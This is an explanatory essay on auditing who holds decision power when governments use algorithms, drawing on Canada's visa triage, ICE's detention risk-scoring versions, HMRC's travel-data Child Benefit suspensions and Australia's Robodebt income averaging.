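# Who decides when government uses algorithms: auditing the human and computational steps of a public decision

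## The steps of a public decision and six audit questions

Public agencies use software in deciding who receives a benefit, who may enter a country, how much tax someone owes and how much care an older person gets at home. The software may apply written rules to a form, estimate a risk from past cases, choose files for inspection or summarise documents. In many of these systems, an official (the public servant or contracted assessor who handles the case) still looks at the result before it takes effect. People usually call this arrangement "human in the loop", and governments often present it as the main safeguard against bad software.

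The assurance that a human makes the final decision describes one step of a longer process. People also wrote the rules and chose which records to pull, and some procedure determined when the official would review the file. According to its entry in a public algorithm register, Avola, a decision-support tool for benefit caseworkers, decides nothing automatically and leaves the final say to caseworkers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls that assurance "comforting but shaky", because caseworkers and the managers who instruct them may take the output for neutral fact. A person entitled to a benefit can then lose it even though a human approved the result. Green's 2022 survey, summarised in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that the oversight often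 gives no meaningful control. The reviewer may lend legitimacy to the output without correcting it.

### From criteria to review

A full decision process has eight steps, though agencies skip some or change the order. For instance, a tax office that assesses most returns by computer has no separate recommendation step. An auditor can still use the full sequence to decide where to look for each kind of influence.

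| Step | What happens | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | Legislators, policy staff, programmers or suppliers fix the rules | Who sets the criteria? |
| Collecting evidence | The agency gathers records and answers, and draws inferences from them | What enters the evidence base? |
| Selecting or sorting cases | Staff or software choose which files get attention, from whom and how soon | What does the official see? Who controls the model? |
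| Presenting the file | A screen, form or summary puts part of the evidence in front of the official | What does the official see? |
| Recommending | Software gives the official a score, a category or a proposed outcome | Who controls the model? |
| Deciding | The official, or software alone, settles the case | Can the official reject the recommendation? |
| Carrying out | A payment starts or stops, a letter goes out, a person stays in detention | Who can stop the process? |
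| Reviewing | A supervisor, tribunal, court or auditor looks again | Who can stop the process? |

Criteria are the rules, weights, thresholds and permitted outcomes that turn facts about a person into a result. The permitted outcomes deserve as much attention as the weights, because if the software offers three levels of support and an official has to choose one of them, the official cannot award a fourth. The evidence base is everything about a person that the process can take into account. It often includes information the official doesn't see and omits information the applicant could have provided.

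Audits can easily leave out sorting because it looks like clerical work. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, describes a large group of tools that help staff prioritise. Analysts still choose whether to escalate a case or dismiss a flag, but the tool has already shaped what they look at. Some of their discretion (the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between outcomes to suit the circumstances) has therefore moved to an earlier moment, which the study calls "attention-setting".

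An official may have the legal right to override the software's recommendation but lack the time or information to justify doing so. Whoever can alter, retrain, inspect or withdraw the software controls the model, and that may be a supplier with no public duties. A successful appeal corrects one person's result, but the same rule can go on producing the same error for everyone else, so an auditor needs to know who can halt the process in a single case and who can halt it in all cases.

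### Decision power

A counterfactual test is a better way to identify who determined an outcome than signatures and job titles, which are poor evidence. The auditor takes one case, keeps the applicant and the earlier steps the same, changes what one person or component did, and lets the later steps run as they normally would. If a different action or output available to that person or component would have changed the outcome, they had decision power over the case. An official who is legally required to accept the system's recommendation has no decision power, and neither does a model whose score nobody reads.

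Whether an option is "open to" an official depends on practical conditions as well as legal authority. An official who may legally refuse a recommendation but has only four minutes and a one-line summary has little practical ability to do so. The test can also miss steps that matter in combination. Suppose a payment has both a fraud flag and a missing document, and either would block it. Removing just one leaves the payment blocked, so neither appears to matter, although together they determined the result. An auditor can check for this by changing a step together with its neighbours before concluding that it has no effect.

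Power over one case differs from power over all cases. Suppose an agency's software recommends refusing every applicant who scores below 40. An official with 500 files can change at most 500 outcomes, one at a time. A manager who raises the threshold to 45 changes the recommendation at once for everyone scoring between 40 and 45, including applicants whose officials are never told of the change.

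Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, draw nearly this distinction. Their strategic decision-maker chooses the algorithm and the social goals it should serve, such as lower unemployment. Their practical decision-makers are the officials who review recommendations about individuals, such as whether a job seeker gets a training course. They show that the strategist does not hold all the power over the population. If officials may depart from the algorithm freely, the strategist has no control over whether the policy achieves its goals. Even if officials may change at most a small fraction ε of recommendations, a strategist who ignores their behaviour can pick the wrong algorithm by the strategist's own standards.

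One remedy they suggest is to choose the algorithm by its worst case. The strategist works out which permitted pattern of overrides would damage the goals most under each candidate algorithm, then picks the candidate that still meets the goals best. Formally, this means choosing the algorithm A that maximises the minimum of F(π), where F measures how well the goals are met and π ranges over the treatment policies that officials could produce with A. The supporting experiment uses a standard machine-learning dataset, so it shows that a few overrides can matter a great deal, but not how often they do in a real office. This matters for an audit because many small powers over single cases can add up, particularly if officials share the same training, instructions or prejudices.

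### Street level, screen level, system level

Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that the people who make social policy in practice are the front-line officials, teachers and police officers who apply general rules to particular people. He called their organisations street-level bureaucracies. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis claimed that information technology was moving this power elsewhere. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) traces the change through large Dutch agencies.

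At street level, officials often knew the applicant personally. They had few detailed rules, so they relied on office custom to fill the gaps. This custom was sometimes unfair. For example, female students received a smaller study grant because officials assumed women could sew their own clothes.

At first, officials used computers only to type up their decisions. Later, computers supplied standard paragraphs of reasoning, and eventually an algorithm produced the decision. By then the official had become a screen-level bureaucrat, who entered forms and checked the output. Officials still had some discretion in how they read and entered the facts, so they could adjust an entry until they got the result they wanted.

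During the 1990s agencies automated the data entry as well, and citizens took over much of the form-filling through the internet. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy the core staff are the people who build and refine the software, "although they never see an individual case". For Dutch child benefit, for example, the municipality sends its record of a newly registered birth to the Social Insurance Bank, whose system prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer made the decision in 77% of cases, in a scheme with just under 2 million claimants. The tax authority's system decided about 90% of 11 million annual returns, and other agencies then used the income figure from each return in their means-tested schemes. If an early step in such a chain introduces a mistake, an official several agencies later can receive it as an established fact.

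Zouridis and his co-authors limit their claim to large agencies that produce decisions in bulk, and do not extend it to the police, social work, schools or courts. They also report evidence against a simple version of their claim. Research on inspectorates found that software narrowed inspectors' freedom but that inspectors acted strategically to protect it. In a 2007 study, Jorna and Wagenaar concluded that freedom to interpret persists at the operational level and that the technology hides it. Auditors should therefore watch someone fill in the form even after they have read the code.

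*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) claims more generally that discretionary power accumulates wherever uncertainty about how the algorithm operates persists. The idea comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state-owned industrial monopoly. Rigid rules governed nearly everything there except machine breakdowns, so discretion moved to the maintenance workers, the only people who could repair the machines. They could largely choose how and when to do repairs, which gave them leverage that the formal hierarchy did not show.

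Pääkkönen and colleagues argue by analogy and illustrate their claim with three cases from earlier literature, so it is more useful as a guide to where to look than as evidence of a general pattern. It fits the Dutch figures rather well. The program could not settle child-benefit files that had a fraud flag, or an international element and too little data in the database, and these were the files that still reached a civil servant. The claim may also explain the power of the software builders. If they alone know how a paragraph of law became a line of code, their position is much like that of Crozier's mechanics.

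### Why officials follow the software

An official with the authority to reject a computer's advice may still follow it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept such advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Citing earlier research, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that this can happen because the computer's output affects how people weigh evidence, how confident they feel and how responsible they think they are.

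Misplaced trust is only one possible reason. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares the human in the loop with the Ming emperors of China. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to concentrate executive power in the throne. Grand Scholars came to draft the responses to state business, and the emperor kept the exclusive right to approve a draft or write a new one. There was so much business that the draft effectively became the decision, since rejecting it meant stopping the flow of work and solving the problem from the beginning. An emperor may have approved drafts without trusting his scholars, because approving took much less effort than rejecting.

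A high rate of agreement between officials and software therefore has at least three possible explanations: automation bias, heavy workloads, or software that is usually right. Auditors can't tell from the rate alone which of these apply. Experimenters learn more by deliberately including wrong advice and counting how many people correct it, and auditors can use the same method.

### Rules, predictions and language models

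The type of software determines what an auditor can inspect and whom to ask about it. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort public-sector systems into five classes (hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic). Researchers easily overlook these distinctions, and 31% of the influential papers in the review motivate their work with one kind of system but study another.

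A rule-based, or hand-coded, algorithm applies rules that people wrote. Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which determine eligibility for public benefits, are examples. Such systems typically failed because programmers had coded a rule wrongly. The auditor can read the rules and ask who approved them. Reading them may not be enough, because thousands of rules interact and a harmless-looking rule can have effects its author never considered. For example, Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that denies benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

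With a predictive model, the computer derives the rule from past cases. An expert can follow the learned rule in a glass-box model, such as a short decision tree, but not in a black-box model, such as a deep neural network, which the auditor has to examine by feeding in test cases and studying the results. Both kinds make it harder to tell who sets the criteria. If the model learns from earlier approvals, the officials who made them helped set the criteria without knowing it, as did the analysts who chose the training cases and the cut-off.

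Language models, the best-known general-purpose systems, learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. An outside company usually trains them, and agencies then adapt them for work such as answering questions or summarising files. The agency may have little access to the training data or the design. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city built on outside models to advise business owners, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model will also give a fluent reason for its output on request, but that reason may have little to do with how it produced the output. Agentic systems also take actions in other computer systems over a period of time. Rystrøm and colleagues regard their use in government as being at a very early stage.

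### Canada's visa triage

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has used predictive models on visitor-visa applications from China and India since 2018 and on those from all other countries since January 2022. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a ministerial briefing from February, describes the current design. The models sort applications and approve eligibility for certain straightforward ones. An officer then checks those applicants for security and criminality and makes the final decision. For all other applications, an officer also assesses eligibility. Only an officer may refuse an application, and the software cannot recommend refusal. Officers learn in training that the lack of an automatic approval is not a reason to refuse.

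The minister's press secretary went further in Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026), saying that AI "plays no role in decision-making on immigration applications". That is hard to reconcile with software that approves eligibility, unless "decision-making" means only the last step.

Automating only approvals still affects people the software does not clear. IRCC reported in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that the system made eligibility assessment 87% faster for non-complex files, and gave a visa approval within the past ten years as one sign of such a file. A similar applicant without that history waits for an officer, who may find her ineligible. IRCC says automation frees officers for complex cases, which could shorten her wait too. In *Is This Not Enough?*,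 Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found applicants on Reddit describing delays that disrupted job offers and family visits around a birth. The researchers think the official impact assessment fails to capture these harms. Reddit posts cannot show how much of the delay the sorting causes.

IRCC also said in 2022 that it sends a share of the automatic approvals for full human review. This review can catch mistaken approvals, but not routine files that the model wrongly left in the slower queue. Officers would also struggle to notice those files, because they see neither the triage rules nor the system's analysis, according to the impact assessment that Das and colleagues analysed. The immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media, in *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification. IRCC replied that refused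 applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration.

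## Who sets the criteria: detention recommendations in United States immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people in the United States, adopted a program called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to advise officers on whom to detain. In June 2017, United States immigration officials updated the program so that it could no longer recommend releasing anyone. Canada's visa software has the opposite restriction, since it cannot recommend a refusal. After the RCA update, an officer and a supervisor still reviewed each case, with the same legal discretion as before.

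Immigration detention is civil. It is supposed to protect the public and make sure people attend their hearings, not to punish them. Congress requires ICE to detain some groups, including people with certain criminal convictions. ICE may detain others while their deportation cases continue, or release them either on a bond of at least $1,500 or on conditions without a bond. To be released, a person has to satisfy an ICE officer that they are not dangerous and will attend their hearings.

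Anyone in the discretionary group whom ICE refuses to release can ask an immigration judge for a bond hearing, but they may wait weeks for it, and many have no lawyer to help them ask. Judges have refused bond in about 54% of these hearings since 2001. ICE's first decision therefore often determines whether someone spends weeks or months in jail.

### How the software reaches a recommendation

The RCA is a rule-based algorithm, so people at ICE chose every factor and weight. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed the rules from scoring tables and training materials obtained through freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, at first replied that it had no records on the risk algorithms. The researchers also asked for the data behind the choice of factors and weights but received none.

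ICE tried the RCA in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. An officer first updates the person's immigration and criminal records, then asks about illness, pregnancy, dependants and other reasons detention might be especially harmful. The software checks whether the law requires detention and calculates two scores.

The public safety score comes mostly from criminal records. In the first version, an offence added between 2 and 7 points depending on its severity, and pending charges counted as well as convictions. ICE's table listed drink-driving and domestic violence as low severity, but a charge of either added 7 points, as many as intentional homicide, if it had brought the person to ICE's attention. A total of 4 or less meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

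The flight risk score came mostly from the interview. Having no stable address added 2 points, and a final deportation order with no appeal pending added 5. Living with close family subtracted 1 point, and having an American spouse or child subtracted 2. Only people who scored −5 or lower counted as low risk, so a low rating required several such ties.

A grid then combined the two levels. The software recommended release for someone with two low scores, and detention with the option of bond for someone with a high score on either measure. For the combinations in between, it made no recommendation and returned "supervisor to determine". It recommended detention without bond mainly where the law required it or where the person had returned after an earlier deportation.

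The officer records whether they agree, and the supervisor makes the final decision. The supervisor's screen shows the risk levels and the recommendation. The supervisor can open the individual factors but doesn't have to. The supervisor must give a written reason for an override, but not for a decision after "supervisor to determine".

Early supervisors did more than approve the software's output. Around the time of the national launch, the software recommended release in 0.8% of cases and left 20% to supervisors, who released 10% of people overall. Supervisors were also harsher than the software in many cases, detaining 76% of people without bond when it had recommended this for 47%.

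### How overrides and policy changed the rules

By February 2013 the override rate was 25%, and drink-driving was the second most common reason for an override. Some field offices never offered bond to people with a drink-driving record and others set a standard bond of $25,000, while the RCA applied one rule everywhere. ICE had told its staff that the RCA did not replace local bond practice.

In January 2014, ICE changed the software's scoring. Headquarters told field offices that the new version would reduce overrides because it would match both the agency's priorities and supervisors' existing decisions. Evans and Koulish found that the changes were based on supervisors' past decisions to detain, with no evidence that people the software had rated low risk went on to offend after release. Although supervisors act last in the procedure, their overrides helped set the criteria for people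 assessed later.

The next major version, in February 2015, followed President Obama's announcement of new enforcement priorities in November 2014. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 flight-risk points, enough on its own for a high rating. ICE also removed bond from the possible recommendations. The priorities were public, but ICE explained the scoring changes in an internal email to field office directors, sent on behalf of Marc Rapp, an assistant director.

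An invented case shows how these versions could affect one person. Suppose police arrest a man for possessing cocaine and the charge is still pending. He has no other record, and the law does not require ICE to detain him. He has lived for years at the same address with his American wife, and he has a work permit. The table applies Evans and Koulish's published scores to his case.

| Version | Public safety | Flight risk | Recommendation |
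|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2, low | −5, low | Release |
| January 2014 | 4, medium | −10, low | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015 | 4, medium | −3, low | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015, if he had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 | 4, medium | 11, high | Detain without bond |

He loses the release recommendation in 2014 because ICE raised the severity it assigned to drug possession and lowered the maximum score for a "low" rating from 4 points to 3. A supervisor who detained him in 2013 would have had to override the software and explain why, but the same decision in 2014 would not have been recorded as an override.

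In February 2017, a month after President Trump took office, Homeland Security Secretary John Kelly issued memoranda telling officers to enforce the law against all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, examined ICE's records for the New York area. Among people with a low public safety rating, the override rate rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May, then dropped in June, when a new version of the software arrived.

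Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, dates that version to 5 June 2017. That version could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also changed the flight-risk scoring and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the software recommended detention in more than nine in ten cases.

It is less clear who ordered the change. Koulish and Evans trace it to Kelly's memoranda. The timing and content fit, but the memoranda are not an instruction to rewrite the software. There also seems to have been no public announcement. Evans and Koulish cite a June 2018 Reuters investigation for the change, and Hausman describes the change to the software as a policy change that was not transparent.

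### Velesaca v. Decker

In February 2020, two men in immigration detention, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, sued the director of ICE's New York field office. They claimed that since mid-2017 the office had followed an unannounced "No-Release Policy" instead of considering each person individually, as the law requires. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed ICE's data for the plaintiffs.

*Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, by Alvin Hellerstein (2020), the federal judge who heard the case, gives figures for people whom the software had rated low on both danger and flight risk. From January 2013 to 5 June 2017, ICE released 348 of 874 (40%) and set a bond for another 61 (7%). From 6 June 2017 to September 2019, it released 9 of 322 (3%) and set a bond for another 3 (1%). The American Civil Liberties Union's press release *NYCLU Lawsuit* reports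 a fall from 47% to 3%, but only the 47% includes people given a bond. If they are included in both periods, the fall is from 47% to just under 4%.

ICE denied that any such policy existed. William Joyce, deputy director of the New York office, said that officers considered each person's circumstances and had good reasons for refusing release in most cases. In fiscal year 2019, 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges, and he said that more people nationwide were missing their hearings after release. ICE's lawyers pointed out that a supervisor made the final decision and that overrides had become more common, and offered this as proof that officials were exercising discretion.

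Hellerstein rejected this account. ICE had not claimed that the people it arrested suddenly became more dangerous in 2017, and the evidence showed that arrests of people with no criminal background had increased. More overrides did not explain the steep rise in refusals. He made a preliminary finding that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed.

On 31 March 2020 he granted an injunction barring the New York office from applying stricter release practices than those in use before 6 June 2017. The injunction did not mention the software, and it did not cover people whose bond applications an immigration judge had already heard. In December the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which represented the plaintiffs, asked the court to enforce it. According to the NYCLU (2020), an ICE witness had testified that the agency had not changed any substantive policy on custody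 decisions, and ICE was still using the June 2017 version of the software.

That filing is evidence that ICE used the RCA in 2020, and the New York data end in 2019, so neither shows whether ICE still relies on it. Its influence in 2025 and 2026 would also depend on how many people the government still considers eligible for release. Mandatory detention already covered about 35% of the New York cases from 2013 to 2019. If the government moves more people into that category, there will be fewer cases that a release recommendation could affect, even if ICE restores it.

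### How much the software changed

The fall from 47% to 4% overstates the effect of the June 2017 version, because the first figure is an average over more than four years in which release was already becoming rarer. Koulish and Evans report that ICE's New York office detained 35% of people with two low ratings without bond in 2014. The share rose to about 67% after the February 2015 version and to between 80% and 100% from 2017. Roughly half of the rise came before Trump took office. Some of the rest probably came from the overrides in spring 2017, when the software still recommended release.

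The ratings also changed. Recent arrivals could hardly get a low flight-risk rating after February 2015, and the plaintiffs' lawyers say in the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* that the 2017 version rated long-standing residents as high risk. "Low risk" therefore described a different kind of person in 2019 than in 2013. A cleaner comparison would score everyone under the same version.

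Hausman's 2025 study avoids much of this problem by comparing all decisions made shortly before and after 5 June. Enforcement policy and the mix of people ICE arrests usually change over weeks or months, so a sudden change on the day of the update is probably due to the update. He found that the chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. This is the best available estimate of the new version's effect, but it combines the effects of the missing release option and the new flight-risk scores. It would also include the effect of any new instructions ICE gave supervisors that day.

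Before the update, officers overrode release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. When the software began recommending detention for nearly everyone, they departed from it only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Hausman suggests ICE's hierarchy may explain some of this, since ICE officers answer to supervisors, while judges who set bail in criminal cases do not. In one study he cites, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

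The near-disappearance of bond in New York supports the same conclusion. Among people legally eligible for bond, the office set it for 559 in 2014, the last full year in which the software could recommend it, and for one in 2016. Supervisors could still offer bond after the software stopped recommending it. An unpublished instruction could also have caused the drop, so the figures alone don't prove that the software did.

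On this evidence, whoever approved the 2017 version had far more decision power than any officer who used it. Enforcement policy and supervisors' habits also account for a good part of the New York figures. Restoring the release recommendation would probably not bring release rates back to their 2013 levels, because officers had often rejected it.

An auditor who read only ICE's override rule would have missed the change, because ICE never prohibited overrides, whereas Australia did for home-care funding. The override rate would also have been misleading. It fell in New York in June 2017 because ICE had changed the recommendations to suit the supervisors who were rejecting them, but the drop could look like growing trust in the software. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs the version history: the date of each change, the rules before and after it, and the possible recommendations under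 each version. The auditor can then run the same cases through successive versions, as the table does for one man, and see whose recommendations change because of the rules alone.

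## What counts as evidence: travel records in British child benefit and averaged income in Australian welfare

ICE changed what happened to detainees by changing the rules it applied to them. In the British and Australian welfare cases, the legal rules stayed the same, but the agencies got the facts wrong. A parent has to live in the United Kingdom to receive Child Benefit, and an unemployed Australian's payment depends on what they earn each fortnight. Neither agency had a reliable record of these facts for everyone, so each inferred them from other data. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, took a missing return flight as a sign that a family had emigrated. Australia's welfare agency assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly across the year.

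The underlying records were often accurate, which makes these errors harder to spot than, say, a machine summary that misreports an asylum interview.

### Missing return flights

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. It checks a claim at the start, but may then have no contact with the parents until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family moves abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these families. In 2021 HMRC began discussing travel records with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and by 2023 the two departments had found a legal basis for sharing them.

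HMRC gives the Home Office the names, birth dates and addresses of claimants. The Home Office checks them against its travel records and tells HMRC which claimants seem to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. At first it checked only flights, and the records came mainly from Advance Passenger Information, which carriers send before departure. Someone who misses a flight or cancels late can therefore appear to have left. The UK does not collect border-control records of people leaving, and the systems the Home Office uses for data sharing hold no border records of people entering.

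A match therefore means that the Home Office found an outbound journey and no return within 12 weeks. To conclude that the family has emigrated, HMRC also has to assume that they boarded the plane and that any return would appear in the flight data. The second assumption fails for a family who flew out and took the ferry home, or who flew from Belfast and returned across the land border from Ireland. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could prompt further enquiries but could not establish residence on its own.

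The first assumption failed for Sharna Vincent and her family, who booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. On 15 October 2025 she received a letter from HMRC about the trip, according to *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, published by The Detail, an investigative news site in Northern Ireland.

### The employment check

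HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. When the Home Office matched a claimant with travel records, experienced staff looked for that person in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages, before contacting them. If a parent had kept a UK job during or after the supposed absence, HMRC usually dropped the case and the payments continued. The check could not help self-employed parents, who are not in PAYE.

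HMRC suspended payments to everyone else and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and considered the pilot a success. The other 39% had been entitled to the payments that HMRC suspended.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved the PAYE check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. The decision came from a May 2025 workshop of operations, analysis and policy staff, who HMRC told the National Audit Office had felt empowered to make it at a working level. When asked in Parliament who had made the decision, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson said only that HMRC had removed the check "at an operational level" (*Child Benefit*, 2026). HMRC's internal auditors later found that the scheme had no senior responsible owner and that nobody had formally assessed the risk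 of the change.

A cross-government board that reviews data-sharing agreements might have caught it. The board had examined the pilot, and the scheme got final approval for wider use in July 2025, two months after the workshop. HMRC did not tell the board about the change because it regarded the check as an internal process that took place after the data had been shared. The board said it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout, but its rules did not clearly require this.

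HMRC has given two explanations for moving the check. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, said in evidence to the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026) that staff wanted to streamline the process and wrongly judged that the change would have no material effect. HMRC told the auditors that the main reason was staffing: the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The explanations are compatible, but the second is more troubling because HMRC dropped the step that needed judgement and still had the temporary staff suspend payments.

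The search period also grew from 12 months to five years. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had started. A 12-month search in 2025 would not have picked up a cancelled trip from 2023. Some families came under suspicion because of absences that had ended before the child was born.

### How many families were eligible

A ministerial answer in November (UK Parliament, 2025) referred to around 23,500 enquiries opened without the PAYE check. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, and compares their outcomes as of April 2026 with those in the pilot.

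| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Otherwise found eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC apologised to MPs mainly for the missing PAYE check, but the table suggests that suspending payments before asking any questions did more damage. Running the check first would have spared roughly 5,300 eligible families, but about 8,800 others would still have lost their payments for a time. These estimates are rough because the check HMRC eventually ran was simpler than the pilot's and easier for claimants to pass.

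Later figures are similar. Marks (2026) reported in a letter to the Treasury Committee that HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases by 27 July 2026 and found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible. Officials told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases there, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. But the gaps in the data on travel between Northern Ireland and Ireland were already documented, so HMRC did not need a pilot to find them.

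HMRC's earlier totals were less reliable. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people as eligible by the end of December, 71% of the total. The table in his September letter lists the December figure as 12,800.

The number found ineligible is also uncertain. In January, Marks described 5,600 open cases as people who had not answered letters or calls and whom HMRC therefore "deemed to have left the country". HMRC's procedure was to end payments to anyone who did not respond. The total found ineligible rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February. Many of these people probably had emigrated, since a family living abroad is less likely to get a letter sent to its old British address. But the figures would also include anyone who had not responded because they had moved house or couldn't face the form. There had been around 300 formal reconsiderations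 by the end of April, and some claimants regained eligibility by sending more evidence.

Once the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some people counted as eligible may not have been.

HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October 2025 from the number of phone calls, and MPs and journalists raised it at about the same time. It had been tracking ineligible claims and money saved, but had no targets for how it treated claimants. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, ran a simplified PAYE check on the open cases and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also gave people four more weeks to respond, apologised and backdated the payments of those it found eligible. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

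### Averaged income

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The department compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported while on benefit with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. Before the scheme, staff who found a discrepancy could ask the employer what it had paid and when. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference, often years later. If the recipient did not supply fortnightly figures, the system spread the total evenly over the period of work the employer had reported, which could be the whole year.

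Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She loses her job, claims benefit from January to June, and truthfully reports that she earns nothing. Her employer's return gives one total for the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June. Dividing A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 when she had no job.

The system turns this into a debt by applying the benefit's income test. This example uses an invented test to keep the sums simple. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a person loses 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above A$100.

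| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt comes to A$5,850. She owes nothing.

A person can earn A$26,000 in a year and nothing in half of its fortnights, so the tax record and her own reports were both correct. They conflict only if one assumes that she earned the money evenly. The average would have been exact for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. But people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year have usually lost or changed jobs, so the method was least reliable for the people the department used it on.

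### What the Royal Commission found

The July 2023 *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an Australian public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The law based each payment on a person's income in the relevant fortnight, so averaged income could not establish a debt unless the person had earned the same amount each fortnight.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised officials that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The 2015 proposal to ministers nevertheless stated that the scheme needed no change in the law.

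More warnings followed. From 2017 the law professor Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the question did not reach a court, and averaging continued for other people. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised. The system kept running until November 2019, when the government conceded a case that Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court.

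Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action in June 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them.

### Why checking the sums does not help

A conscientious official reviewing the Australian woman's file could repeat every calculation and get A$5,850 each time. The employer did report A$26,000, a year has 26 fortnights, and the division and the income test are both right. To find the error, the official would have to question the assumption that she earned the money evenly, then get payslips or bank statements to test it. An official who could see only the annual total would be unable to test that assumption.

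An HMRC official could check Sharna Vincent's file just as carefully and find a matching name, a real booking and no return flight. HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff suspended payments manually and that it did not automate these decisions. This is probably true, but manual suspension did little to protect eligible families, because the official opening an enquiry no longer had to check the employment record that might have contradicted the match. The staff at the May workshop, who removed that record from the first stage, had more decision power over these suspensions than the officials who carried them out.

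They did not control the other steps. Parliament set the residence rule, the Home Office ran the matching, and HMRC managers could halt the whole scheme, as they did in October. Staff also had real influence later in the process, when they weighed claimants' evidence and made the final decision.

### Who had to prove what

An agency would normally need evidence that a person is not entitled to the money before it stops a payment or claims a debt. In both schemes, the agency acted on an inference instead, and the burden of disproving it fell on the person.

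HMRC gave suspended claimants a month to send return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. Those who had apparently travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, got a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. A family that never took its trip had no return ticket to send. HMRC was also asking many families to prove something it could already have inferred from its own payroll records. In its assessment before the rollout, HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people.

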